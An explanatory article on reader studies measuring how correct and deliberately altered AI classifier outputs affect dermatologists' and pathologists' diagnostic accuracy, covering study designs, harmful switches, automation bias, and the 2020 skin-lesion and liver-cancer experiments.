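# Pathologists and dermatologists misled by incorrect AI classifications in reader studies

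## How a reader study measures the effect of AI advice

Dermatologists and pathologists get more diagnoses right when they see a correct suggestion from an AI classifier, and fewer when the suggestion is wrong. Researchers still disagree about whether the correct diagnoses gained outweigh those lost.

A classifier is an AI model that assigns an image to one of several diagnoses, usually with a probability for each. Most of the evidence on how its advice affects clinicians comes from reader studies, in which clinicians (the readers) diagnose a fixed set of images whose correct diagnoses the researchers know. They diagnose the images without the classifier's output (the unaided reading) and with it (the aided reading). Radiologists have run such studies since at least the 1970s, and the US Food and Drug Administration has required one version, the multi-reader multi-case study, before new imaging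 products go on sale, according to *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*.

Two experiments from 2020 found that wrong AI output misled experts as well as beginners. Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, used images of skin lesions. Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, used slides of liver cancer. *Man, Machine, or Both?*, a 2026 comment on skin imaging, objects that a reader study uses lesions that someone has already selected, cropped and confirmed, while clinicians see whatever lesions their patients have.

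### Reading skin and reading tissue

A dermatologist examines a suspicious spot through a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier that cuts glare from the skin and shows structures beneath the surface. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the clinician names the structures, such as a network of pigment, streaks, dots, blood vessels or blue-grey areas, and then either recognises the overall pattern or scores the features against a checklist. The clinician is often deciding whether the spot is a melanoma (a dangerous cancer of the pigment cells) or a nevus (an ordinary mole). Some early melanomas look just like moles, so a dermatologist has to remove many harmless lesions to avoid missing cancers.

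Pathologists examine tissue after a surgeon has removed it. A laboratory cuts the tissue into thin slices and stains them, normally with hematoxylin and eosin, two dyes that colour cell nuclei blue-purple and most of the rest pink. The pathologist then judges the shape and arrangement of the cells. In the liver study, pathologists had to choose between hepatocellular carcinoma, which resembles liver cells, and cholangiocarcinoma, a cancer of the bile ducts. Even specialists struggle with poorly differentiated tumours, which mostly do not look like the tissue they grew from. Pathologists can order further stains and molecular tests, but they choose these based on their first impression of the ordinary slide.

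Both tasks suit image classifiers because much of the evidence is in the image, the list of possible answers is short, and hospitals have archives of images labelled with the diagnosis. The usual model is a convolutional neural network. Training adjusts its internal numbers over thousands of labelled images until its output matches the labels. Tschandl and colleagues trained a network that gives a probability for each of seven diagnoses for every lesion. For tissue, a whole-slide image (a digital scan of an entire microscope slide) can be several gigabytes, so the model classifies small square patches and combines the results. In the liver study, the pathologists chose and uploaded the patches themselves.

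*Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians* (Nuutinen and Leskelä, 2023) covered 29 studies that compared clinicians with and without machine-learning support. In 22 of them, readers saw no background information about the patient on screen. This gives the reader and the classifier the same information, but it also removes knowledge that a clinician could use to overrule a bad suggestion.

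### What counts as a right answer

The reference diagnosis is the one the researchers treat as correct, and it rarely comes from a single source. Of the 1,511 images in the test collection that Tschandl and colleagues drew on, 786 had a pathology report on the removed lesion. Another 458 showed lesions that had not changed over more than a year and a half of repeated imaging. The researchers relied on expert agreement for 260 straightforward lesions that had not been removed, and on confocal microscopy, a laser technique that images cells in living skin, for the last 7. They excluded lesions with ambiguous pathology reports, which makes the scoring fairer but leaves the test set with fewer ambiguous cases than doctors see in practice.

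In the liver study, a specialist pathologist confirmed each diagnosis using extra stains, radiology and clinical records that the readers never saw. The reference diagnosis in a reader study is usually based on more information than the readers have.

The reference diagnosis is less reliable for melanoma. When Elmore and colleagues gave 187 US pathologists sets of pigmented skin lesions, agreement between pathologists was only 55%, according to *Second Diagnostic Opinion by Experienced Dermatopathologists*. Pathologists mostly agree on plainly benign moles and advanced invasive melanomas, as *Molecular Biomarkers for Melanoma Screening, Diagnosis and Prognosis* notes. They disagree most about the lesions in between. Some of the answers and AI advice that a reader study marks wrong are therefore defensible.

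Researchers summarize the marked answers with three measures. Suppose a set contains 20 melanomas and 80 moles, and a reader calls 16 of the melanomas malignant and 60 of the moles benign. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the reader calls malignant, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of harmless lesions that the reader calls benign, here 60 out of 80, or 75%. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct, here 16 plus 60 out of 100, or 76%.

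Accuracy depends on the mix of cases. A reader who called every one of these lesions benign would score 80%, better than the reader above, but would miss every melanoma. In a set with equal numbers of melanomas and moles, the same reader would score 50%. Real readers also differ in how readily they call a lesion benign. In a meta-analysis that Pham and colleagues cite, experienced dermatologists using dermoscopy had a sensitivity of 85.7% and a specificity of 81.3% for melanoma, while primary care physicians had 49.5% and 91.3%. The primary care physicians correctly called most moles benign but missed about half the melanomas.

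With more than two possible diagnoses, accuracy also becomes a poorer measure of clinical harm. A reader who calls a melanoma a basal cell carcinoma (a common, slower-growing skin cancer) is wrong, but the lesion may well be removed anyway. Calling the melanoma a mole also counts as one error, though it could mean the cancer is left in place.

### Sequential and crossover designs

In a sequential design, the reader answers unaided, then sees the classifier's output for the same image and may revise the answer. Tschandl and colleagues used this design. Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018) explain in *Memory bias in observer-performance literature* that remembering the first reading is not a problem here, because the reader is meant to have it in mind. However, the design does not separate the effect of the AI from the effect of a second look, when readers may notice a feature they had missed even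 without a classifier. Readers may also take less care over a first answer that they know they can change, or defend it once they have committed to it.

One result suggests that a second look alone has little effect on diagnoses. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy* (Maron, Utikal and colleagues, 2020), twelve dermatologists diagnosed all their images unaided, then went through them again with their own earlier answers and the classifier's output on the screen. They practically never changed an answer when the classifier agreed with it. But agreement is itself a reason to stop looking, so measuring the effect of the second look separately would require a group that reviewed the images again without AI.

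In a crossover design, each reader reads every case both aided and unaided, in separate sessions weeks apart. Kiani and colleagues had each pathologist read half of the slides with the assistant and half without, then swap the halves after a break of at least two weeks. Two weeks may be too short for readers to forget the cases. Haygood and colleagues found a median gap of 14 days in the radiology experiments they reviewed, and cite research in which conscious memory of the images was gone after 50 days. But the pathologists in the Kiani study read half the slides aided first and half unaided first, so anything they remembered should have helped both conditions about equally.

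If all participants read the images without AI first and with it later, any benefit from practice or memory adds to the apparent benefit of the AI. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used this order in *Stuck on Suggestions*, where 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images unaided, and then with AI two weeks later.

In a crossover, readers sometimes change their minds between sessions for reasons unrelated to the AI, which makes it harder to count how often AI misleads them. Elmore and colleagues' pathologists, working without AI, matched their own earlier diagnosis only 67% of the time. They read the same glass slides at least eight months apart, as *Concordance and Reproducibility of Melanoma Staging* describes. Those cases ranged from benign to invasive, with more than 50 diagnostic terms to choose from, so a choice between two liver cancers should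 produce fewer reversals, though it will still produce some.

A crossover study can give a fair estimate of how wrong advice changes accuracy, but a raw count of reversals from the same data overstates the harm because it includes random errors. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 100 slides, and a reader who ignores it completely is right 90% of the time and makes errors at random. Of the 90 slides this reader gets right in the unaided session, about 9 will be wrong in the aided session and will look like errors caused by the advice. About 9 of the 10 slides first read wrongly will be right in the aided session, so accuracy stays at 90%.

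Some researchers combine the two designs. In a chest X-ray study, *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, six radiologists tried two versions of a detection tool in sessions a month apart. In each session they read every image unaided and then aided. Comparing the two readings within a session removes the effect of drift between sessions, but the aided reading is again a second look at the same image.

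### Where the wrong advice comes from

A study of the harm from wrong advice needs examples of it, and the simplest source is the model's own errors, which Kiani et al., Maron et al. and Rosbach et al. all used. Rosbach et al. preferred a working model because it let them watch experts respond to realistic mistakes. But a good model makes few mistakes, and those may fall on unusually hard images. Comparing aided and unaided readings of the same images accounts for their difficulty, but the number of mistakes is still small.

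Tschandl and colleagues instead altered the network's output. When the network gave the correct diagnosis the highest probability, they rearranged the probabilities to favour a random incorrect one. This lets researchers create as many errors as they want, but on images the network had classified correctly, and the errors can differ from real ones. A real classifier tends to have lower confidence when it is wrong. In the study by Maron and colleagues, the classifier's confidence was about half as high for wrong answers as for right ones, and the dermatologists could see that figure. An altered output can give a high probability to a diagnosis that no real model would have proposed. It may therefore mislead readers more than a real error would, because the usual sign of doubt is missing, or less, because the diagnosis looks absurd.

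Researchers can also build a case set with a fixed number of incorrect AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. That gap of about 37 points combines the benefit of correct advice with the harm of incorrect advice, so it doesn't measure the harm alone. The researchers also chose the error rate of 12 in 40, and an average over all the cases would depend heavily on that choice.

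### Helpful and harmful switches

The reader's unaided answer and the classifier's answer can each be right or wrong for any image. The table continues the invented example of 100 lesions, in which the reader is right on 76 and the classifier on 82.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reader right unaided** | 66 lesions: the advice confirms a correct answer | 10 lesions: a harmful switch is possible |
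| **Reader wrong unaided** | 16 lesions: a helpful switch is possible | 8 lesions: the advice offers no way to the right answer |

A helpful switch is a change from a wrong unaided diagnosis to the right one after correct AI advice. A harmful switch is a change from a right unaided diagnosis to a wrong one after incorrect AI advice; some papers call it a negative consultation. If the reader makes 8 of the 16 possible helpful switches and 4 of the 10 possible harmful ones, the net gain is 4 correct diagnoses, and accuracy rises from 76% to 80%. These averages don't show that four patients lost a correct diagnosis. Net gain also doesn't show which diagnoses changed. If the 8 correct diagnoses gained were of moles and the 4 lost were of melanomas, the reader would be more accurate overall but miss more cancers.

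If a study offers only two diagnoses, a reader and a classifier that are both wrong must have chosen the same diagnosis. They can choose different wrong diagnoses when there are seven, and the reader may switch from one wrong answer to another, which leaves accuracy unchanged.

The rate of harmful switches depends on the denominator. For example, four harmful switches are 40% of the 10 lesions where one was possible, but 4% of all 100 aided readings. Maron and colleagues report the first kind of figure and Rosbach and colleagues the second, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

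Researchers often treat harmful switches as a measure of automation bias, a term from aviation research for the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without weighing the evidence against it. But a harmful switch can also follow from good reasoning. A dermatologist who knows that the classifier is usually more accurate may think the case over, reasonably defer to it, and sometimes end up with the wrong answer. Automation bias can also occur without an explicit suggestion. Syrnioti, Polónia and colleagues (2024), in *Human–machine interaction in computational cancer pathology*, describe the worry that pathologists who have long used a reliable tool will look mainly at the spots it highlights and miss small features elsewhere on the slide.

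Anchoring is the effect of a suggested value on a later estimate, even when the reader does not fully adopt the suggestion. It is easiest to see when the answer is a number. A pathologist might estimate that 20% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, see an AI estimate of 40%, and move halfway towards it, to 30%. If the true figure is 20%, the advice has made the estimate worse, although the pathologist did not fully adopt it.

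## Skin lesions, 2020: 302 clinicians and a deliberately altered classifier

Tschandl and colleagues compared different ways of showing a classifier's output to clinicians. They then altered the most useful display to favour wrong diagnoses and measured how much accuracy readers lost. In smaller experiments, they tested the same network on photographs taken by patients, used it to give doctors a second opinion on their own past cases, and drew a lesson from it for medical students.

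### The network and its seven diagnoses

The network was a ResNet34, a 34-layer convolutional network with shortcuts that carry information past some layers, which makes deep networks easier to train. It was already trained to classify everyday photographs, and the researchers trained it further on HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 dermoscopic images. They gave errors on rarer diagnoses more weight so that moles would not dominate the training.

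Tschandl's *The HAM10000 dataset* lists seven categories of lesion. The 2020 study counted three as malignant: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma, and a group combining actinic keratoses with intraepithelial carcinomas. Lesions in this last group grow in the surface layer of the skin, are often caused by sun damage, and can turn into invasive cancer. The four benign categories are moles, benign keratinocytic lesions (such as age spots and the warty growths called seborrheic keratoses), dermatofibromas (small, firm nodules) and vascular lesions (growths of blood vessels).

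On the 1,511 test images, the network had 80.3% accuracy and 77.7% mean recall. Mean recall is the share of correct answers within each diagnosis, averaged over the seven diagnoses, so a rare diagnosis counts as much as a common one. By these measures, the network did better than most of the human readers who diagnosed the same collection in an earlier study.

### The readers and their batches of 28 images

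The test ran on a website designed mainly for phones. Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler write in *Human and artificial intelligence make a great team* that they turned the task into a game to attract as many experts as possible. They recruited through the mailing lists and social media of the International Society of Dermoscopy, and 302 readers from 41 countries took part. These included 169 board-certified dermatologists, 77 dermatologists in training and 38 general practitioners. Readers stated how long they had used dermoscopy and took short screening tests to check whether their skill matched their stated experience.

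Each batch contained 28 images, four drawn at random from each of the seven diagnoses. The test was sequential, with one form of support for each image, and the researchers balanced these forms across the diagnoses. They kept at most five tests per reader and dropped any test with fewer right answers than guessing would produce. They collected 512 tests and 13,428 ratings.

Each of the seven diagnoses filled a seventh of every batch, though no clinic sees them in equal numbers. Of the 1,412 different images that readers diagnosed, 809 showed moles and only 43 showed actinic keratoses or intraepithelial carcinomas. Readers gained 31.5 points on the actinic keratosis group, far more than on any other. Because that group made up a seventh of each batch, it accounts for about 4.5 points of the overall gain, or roughly a third. A clinician who rarely sees pigmented actinic keratoses can expect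 a smaller improvement from the same network.

### Four forms of support

| Form of support | What the reader saw | Mean answering time | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI probabilities | The network's probability for each of the seven diagnoses | 4.6 seconds | Rose from 63.6% to 77.0% |
| Malignancy score | The network's probability that the lesion was malignant | 5.2 seconds | No improvement |
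| Similar images | The four most similar training images for each diagnosis | 16.5 seconds | No improvement |
| Crowd probabilities | The share of earlier human readers who chose each diagnosis | 4.5 seconds | Improved |

Unaided answers took 5.6 seconds on average. The crowd probabilities came from 511 people who had rated the images in previous research.

The malignancy score failed to raise accuracy largely because the researchers marked answers on the specific diagnosis. A score of 84% suggests that a lesion is not a mole, but the reader must still choose between melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis. A score of 3% leaves four benign diagnoses to choose from. Tschandl and colleagues think such a score could still help with a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to take a biopsy.

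Readers did respond to the estimated risk of cancer. On average, they switched between a benign and a malignant diagnosis at a malignancy probability below 25%, although nobody had given them a cutoff. At that cutoff, the network would detect more cancers than at 50% and come closer to the best combined sensitivity and specificity. Readers apparently took a one-in-four chance of cancer seriously, as they would in a clinic.

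The researchers found similar images by comparing the lists of numbers that the network computes to describe each image, and choosing the training images with the closest lists. The display therefore relied on the same network as the probabilities. It showed four thumbnails for every diagnosis, so the number of matches didn't favour any diagnosis, and readers had to judge for themselves which set looked most like the lesion. They enlarged few thumbnails, and fewer as the test went on. Tschandl and colleagues tested only one such display, and they cite work in pathology where doctors found image search more useful once they could refine the results.

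The crowd probabilities show that the format mattered at least as much as whether an AI had produced the numbers. The researchers also combined readers' answers with the network's, without anyone having to decide whether to accept the advice. Using 600 images with at least three ratings each, they took the most common answer among small random groups of readers. Single readers averaged 64.8%, the groups 73.7% and the network 76.9%. Averaging the groups' votes with the network's probabilities gave 81.0%, which means the readers and the network made partly different mistakes.

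Individual readers with AI support did not clearly outperform the network. In batches with equal numbers of each diagnosis, the aided readers reached 77.0% accuracy, and the network's expected accuracy is its mean recall, 77.7%. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025) reports a similar result from a later experiment with a stronger model on the same test collection. The accuracy of 41 readers rose from 69% to 80% with AI probabilities, while the AI alone scored 81%. Its authors think this is because clinicians accept some suggestions and reject others. Some of the rejected suggestions must be correct.

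### Experience, confidence and the size of the probability

Less experienced readers gained more, but the relationship was weak. The correlation between experience and net gain was −0.18 (95% confidence interval −0.28 to −0.07). Squaring the correlation shows that experience accounts for only about 3% of the variation in gain among readers. Readers in the least experienced group changed 26.0% of their diagnoses after seeing the AI probabilities, compared with 14.7% in the most experienced group.

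Confidence made a clearer difference. The researchers inferred confidence from response time, counting an answer as confident if it came faster than that reader's own average. Experts gained 13.4 points on answers they had been unsure of and lost 0.7 points on confident ones. Tschandl and colleagues conclude that a confident expert should ignore the AI or not use it at all.

The evidence for this advice is thin. The expert group had 15 members, and the interval around the 0.7-point loss runs from a loss of 6.8 points to a gain of 5.4. Experts also tend to answer quickly on easy images, where they are usually right already and have little to gain. The rule would still protect them from some harmful switches. When the network's top diagnosis differed from theirs, experts switched 29.8% of the time even if they had been confident, and 53.9% of the time if they had not. The least experienced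 readers tended to accept the network's diagnosis even when they had been confident of their own.

Later research supports the idea that experts gain less from AI. In the 2025 experiment on the same images, accuracy rose by 17 points among the least competent readers and by 6 among the most competent. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, reports a wider gap for sensitivity, which rose with AI from 64.6% to 92.5% among generalists and from 84.2% to 86.3% among expert dermatologists. But the generalists' specificity fell by 6.3 points, so some of their extra sensitivity came from calling more harmless lesions malignant.

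Readers who changed their diagnosis almost always moved to the one the network ranked first. Those who kept a diagnosis that differed from the network's first choice had usually picked its second or third. Readers were also more willing to switch when the network gave its top diagnosis a much higher probability than it gave theirs. For example, a reader who had answered "mole" would be more likely to change to melanoma if the network gave 90% to melanoma and 5% to mole than if it gave 50% and 40%.

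This is sensible when a classifier's confidence reflects how often it is right, but it also means that a confidently wrong classifier is likely to mislead readers more often.

### Altering the probabilities

Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler recall that suggestions from the journal's editor and reviewers led them to expand the study and include a test of what they call "rogue" AI. In practice, a classifier can fail when images differ from those it was trained on or, more rarely, when someone tampers with an image to fool it.

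The new experiment ran for about a month in early 2020, with 155 readers and only the seven-way AI probabilities as support. Each test had 17 images:

- seven from the earlier test collection, one for each diagnosis, with the network's real output
- two from the same collection with altered output
- eight that patients had photographed themselves for a telemedicine trial.

The researchers did not disclose where the images came from.

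Each altered output showed the network's highest probability next to a randomly chosen wrong diagnosis. For example, if the network had correctly rated a lesion 90% likely to be melanoma, the altered output might show 90% next to "vascular lesion" and one of the small probabilities next to "melanoma".

The median reader gained 9.5 points in accuracy with the real output and lost 6.3 points with the altered output. Both changes were far larger than chance would explain. In the main experiment, readers got about 64% of images right unaided. If their unaided accuracy was the same on the images shown with altered output, a drop of 6.3 points would mean losing about one correct answer in ten. Readers still kept most of their correct answers, even though the display ranked a wrong diagnosis first.

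These net figures do not separate harmful switches from corrections readers made on a second look. But a display that favours a wrong diagnosis offers little help towards the right one, so the loss on the altered images is probably close to the effect of harmful switches alone. The gain on the other images is harder to interpret because they still included the network's ordinary mistakes.

### Were the experts misled?

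The finding that wrong advice also misled experts is based on little data. Only 14 of the 155 readers had more than ten years of experience, while 65 had less than one. The reported significance test pools all the readers, so it could show a significant effect even if the experts had not become less accurate.

Each reader also saw few altered images. Each test had two, so the accuracy of someone who took it once could only change by 0, 50 or 100 points in either direction. A median loss of 6.3 points means at least some readers took the test more than once, but the experts' average still depends on a few images each. The experiment makes it plausible that experts lose accuracy after wrong advice, but it cannot give a reliable estimate of how much they lose or show whether they lose less than beginners.

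A larger experiment gives a better estimate for specialists. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested 223 dermatologists with an average of 15.5 years in the field. Each rated 24 lesions on a sliding scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant, then saw the AI's rating and could move the slider. The researchers told them that the AI was about 80% accurate, and made it give wrong ratings for 5 randomly chosen lesions.

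In 569 cases, the dermatologists had the right answer before receiving wrong advice. They kept it in 487 of these, or 85.6%, and switched to a wrong answer in the other 82. When they started with a wrong answer and received correct advice, they corrected only 139 of 1,384 answers, or 10%. Overall accuracy rose by about 1 percentage point. More experienced dermatologists trusted and relied on the AI slightly less, but those with more than five years of experience gained about as much accuracy as the rest.

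Specialists in this study were therefore misled about one time in seven when they had been right and the AI was wrong. Küper and colleagues counted any rating between 41 and 60 as incorrect, so that figure could include dermatologists who became less certain but never called the lesion benign, for example by moving the slider from 65 to 58. More extreme AI ratings might also have persuaded more of the dermatologists. The AI's ratings always stayed 15 to 25 points away from the ends of the scale, and readers in the 2020 study switched most readily when the network was very sure.

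General practitioners did much worse in a small British pilot study. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, Micocci, Borsci and colleagues (2021) showed 50 of them ten skin lesions with advice from a fictitious AI, which was wrong on two. On those two lesions, correct diagnoses fell from 46% to 22%. One was malignant, but the AI classified it as benign, an error that could delay treatment. Seven in ten of the doctors hadn't used a dermatoscope in the previous year, and those who used one regularly were better at rejecting the wrong advice.

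The study used only two misleading cases, so the size of that drop depends heavily on which lesions the researchers picked. The doctors also knew they were in a simulation. Still, they lost about half their correct answers, while the dermatologists in the larger experiment lost about a seventh. This fits the view that knowledge of skin disease gives some protection against incorrect AI classifications, although the two studies used different images and displays.

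### How the altered output differs from a real error

The altered probabilities were probably more confident than the network's genuine mistakes. Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues (2023), in *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer*, trained an ordinary network on the same HAM10000 images and measured its uncertainty on the same 1,511 test images. They used Shannon entropy, which describes how widely a set of probabilities is spread:

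$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{7} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of diagnosis $i$. The entropy is 0 bits when one diagnosis has 100%, 1 bit when two diagnoses have 50% each, and about 2.8 bits when all seven are equally likely. The network's median entropy was 0.30 bits over all the images, about the same as for a 95%/5% split between two diagnoses. On the 298 images it got wrong, the median was 1.13 bits, slightly more than for an even split between two diagnoses.

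The 2020 experiment altered the classifier's output by reassigning the same seven probabilities to different diagnoses, which left the entropy unchanged. The altered output therefore had the same confidence as the correct output it replaced. Because readers responded to large gaps in probability, that confidence should have made the false diagnosis more persuasive.

The choice of false diagnosis had the opposite effect. Real classifiers tend to confuse lesions that look alike. The ordinary network of Barata and colleagues recognised only 61.4% of melanomas. Retraining it with heavier penalties for missed cancers raised that figure to 79.5%, mainly because it then correctly identified melanomas it had previously called moles. Picking a melanoma's false diagnosis at random from the six wrong categories would give "mole" only about one time in six. The other five categories include diagnoses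 that an experienced reader could easily dismiss.

It is unclear which of the two effects is larger, and the 6.3-point loss provides little information about the most dangerous error, in which the AI classifies a melanoma as a mole with high confidence.

Results with the retrained network give some support to the idea that a less confident classifier helps dermatologists more. Its accuracy was about the same as the ordinary network's, 79.2% against 77.8%, but its probabilities were more spread out, especially when it was wrong. In a reader study, 89 dermatologists made the correct diagnosis 68.0% of the time unaided, 75.3% with the ordinary network and 79.9% with the retrained one. But the retrained network was also better at recognising melanomas, so its lower confidence may not be the reason for the extra gain.

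### Patients' own photographs

Tschandl and colleagues also tested the network outside the curated test collection, on 1,521 dermoscopic photographs that 93 people at high risk of skin cancer had taken of their own lesions. Some images were blurred, and some showed types of lesion missing from the training set. The network gave the correct specific diagnosis for 53.9% of the photographs, compared with 76.2% of the curated images. HMP Global Learning Network's *Foundation AI Model Surpasses Early-Career Dermatologists but Falls Short of Experts* summarises a study in which a first-generation network had a similar score, 56.7%, on everyday cases.

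The researchers then used the network to sort patients without a clinician, flagging any photograph with a malignancy probability of at least 17%. One flagged photograph was enough to flag the lesion, and one flagged lesion was enough to flag the patient. Each extra photograph therefore raised the chance of both catching a cancer and raising a false alarm. Sensitivity rose from 58.7% for single photographs to 95.2% for patients, while specificity fell from 93.3% to 59.2%. None of the lesions was a melanoma, the most dangerous skin cancer, so the test doesn't show whether the network would have caught one.

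Clinicians also diagnosed some of these photographs with the network's help, and the least experienced improved to about the level of experts. But for this part, the researchers removed blurred images and the types of lesion that the network had never seen. A real classifier is most likely to fail on those images, and readers' responses to such failures would have been a useful check on the experiment with altered probabilities.

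### A second opinion on past cases

In another experiment, eleven physicians in Vienna, eight board-certified dermatologists and three in training, reassessed lesions from their own patients. The researchers selected 79 lesions that surgeons had removed after these physicians examined the patients in person. The physicians later saw the images, the patient's age and sex, the position of the lesion and the network's probabilities. The researchers did not tell them that they had treated the patient before.

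Correct specific diagnoses rose from 55.6% to 75.0%. The physicians changed 7 of 45 decisions on benign lesions from removal to monitoring, and the researchers found no matching increase in wrong changes for malignant lesions. Fewer people might have needed surgery if the physicians had seen the network's output at the first visit.

The comparison has no control group, so it mixes the effect of the AI with the effects of other changes. The physicians made their first diagnosis in a clinic with the patient present, and their second at a screen with no time limit, choosing from a list of the seven categories plus "other". Some of the improvement might have occurred without the AI.

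The selection of cases also limits what the experiment can show about harm. Every lesion had been removed, so the set contained no cancers that the physicians had originally left in place, and the experiment could not test whether the network's output would help them catch one. The output could still have led them to leave a cancer in place, but the set had only 15 melanomas, so an error that happened once in 50 melanomas would probably not have appeared. Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler acknowledge that the experiment was retrospective and say that regulations ruled out a prospective trial in the time they had.

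### What students learned from the network

The researchers also investigated why the network did so much better than people on actinic keratoses, using Grad-CAM, a method that colours the parts of an image that most influence a network's output. For actinic keratoses, the network relied more on the skin around the lesion than it did for other diagnoses. This makes medical sense because the years of sun exposure that cause actinic keratoses also damage the surrounding skin.

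The researchers turned this into a tip for 189 fourth-year medical students. After a 30-minute introduction to dermoscopy, the students diagnosed 25 images. The lecturer then told them to look for sun damage around the lesion, and they took the same test again. Correct answers for actinic keratoses rose from 32.5% to 47.3%, and overall accuracy rose from 55.2% to 59.1%. Six of the 25 images showed actinic keratoses, so improvement on that diagnosis accounts for nearly all of the overall rise. The students saw no AI suggestions during either test, so a wrong one could not mislead them.

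## Liver cancer slides, 2020: eleven pathologists and a model that was wrong one time in six

Kiani and colleagues recorded how eleven Stanford pathologists responded to a model's predictions when telling two kinds of liver cancer apart. The model was wrong in about one reading in six. These were its own mistakes, whereas researchers in the skin study altered a network's output to measure the effect of wrong advice. The pathologists did better when the model was right and worse when it was wrong, and their overall accuracy barely changed.

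### Why the diagnosis changes the treatment

Hepatocellular carcinoma accounts for 75–85% of cancers that start in the liver and cholangiocarcinoma for another 10–15% (Sökeland, Brönnimann and colleagues, 2025, *Clinically Uncertain Liver Masses*). Surgeons remove either cancer when they can, but the treatments differ when they can't. *Redefining Liver Transplantation Indications for Hepatic Malignancies* (Romeo, Di Nardo and colleagues, 2026) describes a transplant as the standard treatment for early hepatocellular carcinoma that surgeons cannot cut out, because it also replaces the diseased liver around the tumour. Transplantation is still experimental for cholangiocarcinoma inside the liver.

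The two cancers are also treated with different drugs. Standard treatment for advanced cholangiocarcinoma in the liver combines two chemotherapy drugs, gemcitabine and cisplatin, with the immunotherapy durvalumab, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Immunotherapy with or without Radiation Therapy*. For hepatocellular carcinoma, European guidelines favour combinations without chemotherapy, such as atezolizumab with bevacizumab, according to Clínic Barcelona's *New ESMO clinical guidelines for the diagnosis and treatment of hepatocellular carcinoma*.

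In *Incidental/Misdiagnosed Intrahepatic Cholangiocarcinoma and Combined Hepatocellular-Cholangiocarcinoma*, Yilmaz, Özer and colleagues (2026) reviewed 261 patients at a Turkish transplant centre who received part of a living donor's liver for what doctors believed was hepatocellular carcinoma. Pathologists found cholangiocarcinoma, alone or alongside hepatocellular carcinoma, in 18 of the removed livers, and the cancer came back in 6 of those patients. The centre would not have transplanted the 18 patients had it known. Doctors there had relied mainly on scans, so these were not errors in reading slides, but a pathologist who confuses the two cancers on a biopsy could also lead doctors to perform a transplant they would otherwise have ruled out.

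Kiani and colleagues designed their assistant for pathologists working outside their speciality. Their main example was an after-hours operation during which the surgeon needs an answer from an on-call pathologist who may rarely see liver tumours.

### From a patch of tumour to two probabilities

In an aided reading, the pathologist opened the slide in an image viewer, found an area of tumour, cropped a square about half a millimetre across and uploaded it to a web page. Within seconds, the page showed a probability and a heatmap for each of the two cancers. The pathologist had to upload at least one patch and could upload more before recording a diagnosis. The system did not need scans of whole slides, so a laboratory with only a microscope, a camera and an internet connection could use it.

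The heatmaps were class activation maps, which show where in the patch the network found features it associates with a diagnosis. In outline, the brightness for diagnosis $c$ at position $(x,y)$ is

$$M_c(x,y) = p_c \sum_k w_{c,k}\, f_k(x,y)$$

Here $f_k(x,y)$ is how strongly the network's last image layer detects feature $k$ at position $(x,y)$, $w_{c,k}$ is that feature's weight for diagnosis $c$, and $p_c$ is the model's probability for that diagnosis. Multiplying by $p_c$ makes the map brighter when the model is more confident, even if it predicts the wrong cancer.

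The heatmap and the probability come from the same features and weights, so the heatmap is not independent evidence for the diagnosis. It could still help a pathologist reject wrong advice, for example if its bright areas fell on inflamed tissue instead of tumour cells. Every aided reading included heatmaps, so the experiment can't show whether the heatmaps made wrong advice easier to spot or more convincing.

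Uyumazturk, Kiani and colleagues (2019) describe the network's training in *Deep Learning for the Digital Pathologic Diagnosis of Cholangiocarcinoma and Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, a preprint on the same experiment. They started with a network trained on everyday photographs and trained it further on 20,000 patches from just 20 slides, each from a different patient. They trained 50 versions with different settings, kept the 10 that did best on another 24 slides, and chose the one with the highest accuracy on a further 26.

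The chosen version correctly classified 23 of those last 26 slides (88.5%). That figure probably overstates its accuracy a little, because the researchers picked the version for its score on those slides. On the 80 Stanford slides in the reader study, its mean accuracy was 84.2%.

### Eighty slides, read twice

The 80 slides came from 80 patients who had tumours removed at Stanford between 2011 and 2017. Half had hepatocellular carcinoma and half cholangiocarcinoma. Each pathologist began with four practice slides, learning the correct diagnosis before trying the assistant, and then read the 80 slides in eight blocks of ten. The researchers randomly assigned the pathologists to begin with or without assistance. In the second session of the crossover, at least two weeks later, the pathologists read the same slides in the same order, but with the assistant on the other half.

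Three of the eleven were gastrointestinal specialists who diagnosed these cancers routinely and had 8, 8 and 35 years of experience. Three specialised in other organs and had 16 to 29 years of experience, but had not diagnosed either cancer for at least five years. Three were trainees. The last two, whom Kiani and colleagues labelled "not otherwise classified", had practised independently for only a year, in other specialities, but had seen both cancers during recent general training.

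| Group | Correct unaided | Correct aided | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gastrointestinal specialists (3) | 227 of 240 (94.6%) | 231 of 240 (96.3%) | +4 |
| Other specialists (3) | 202 of 240 (84.2%) | 209 of 240 (87.1%) | +7 |
| Trainees (3) | 206 of 240 (85.8%) | 215 of 240 (89.6%) | +9 |
| Not otherwise classified (2) | 155 of 160 (96.9%) | 149 of 160 (93.1%) | −6 |
| All eleven | 790 of 880 (89.8%) | 804 of 880 (91.4%) | +14 |

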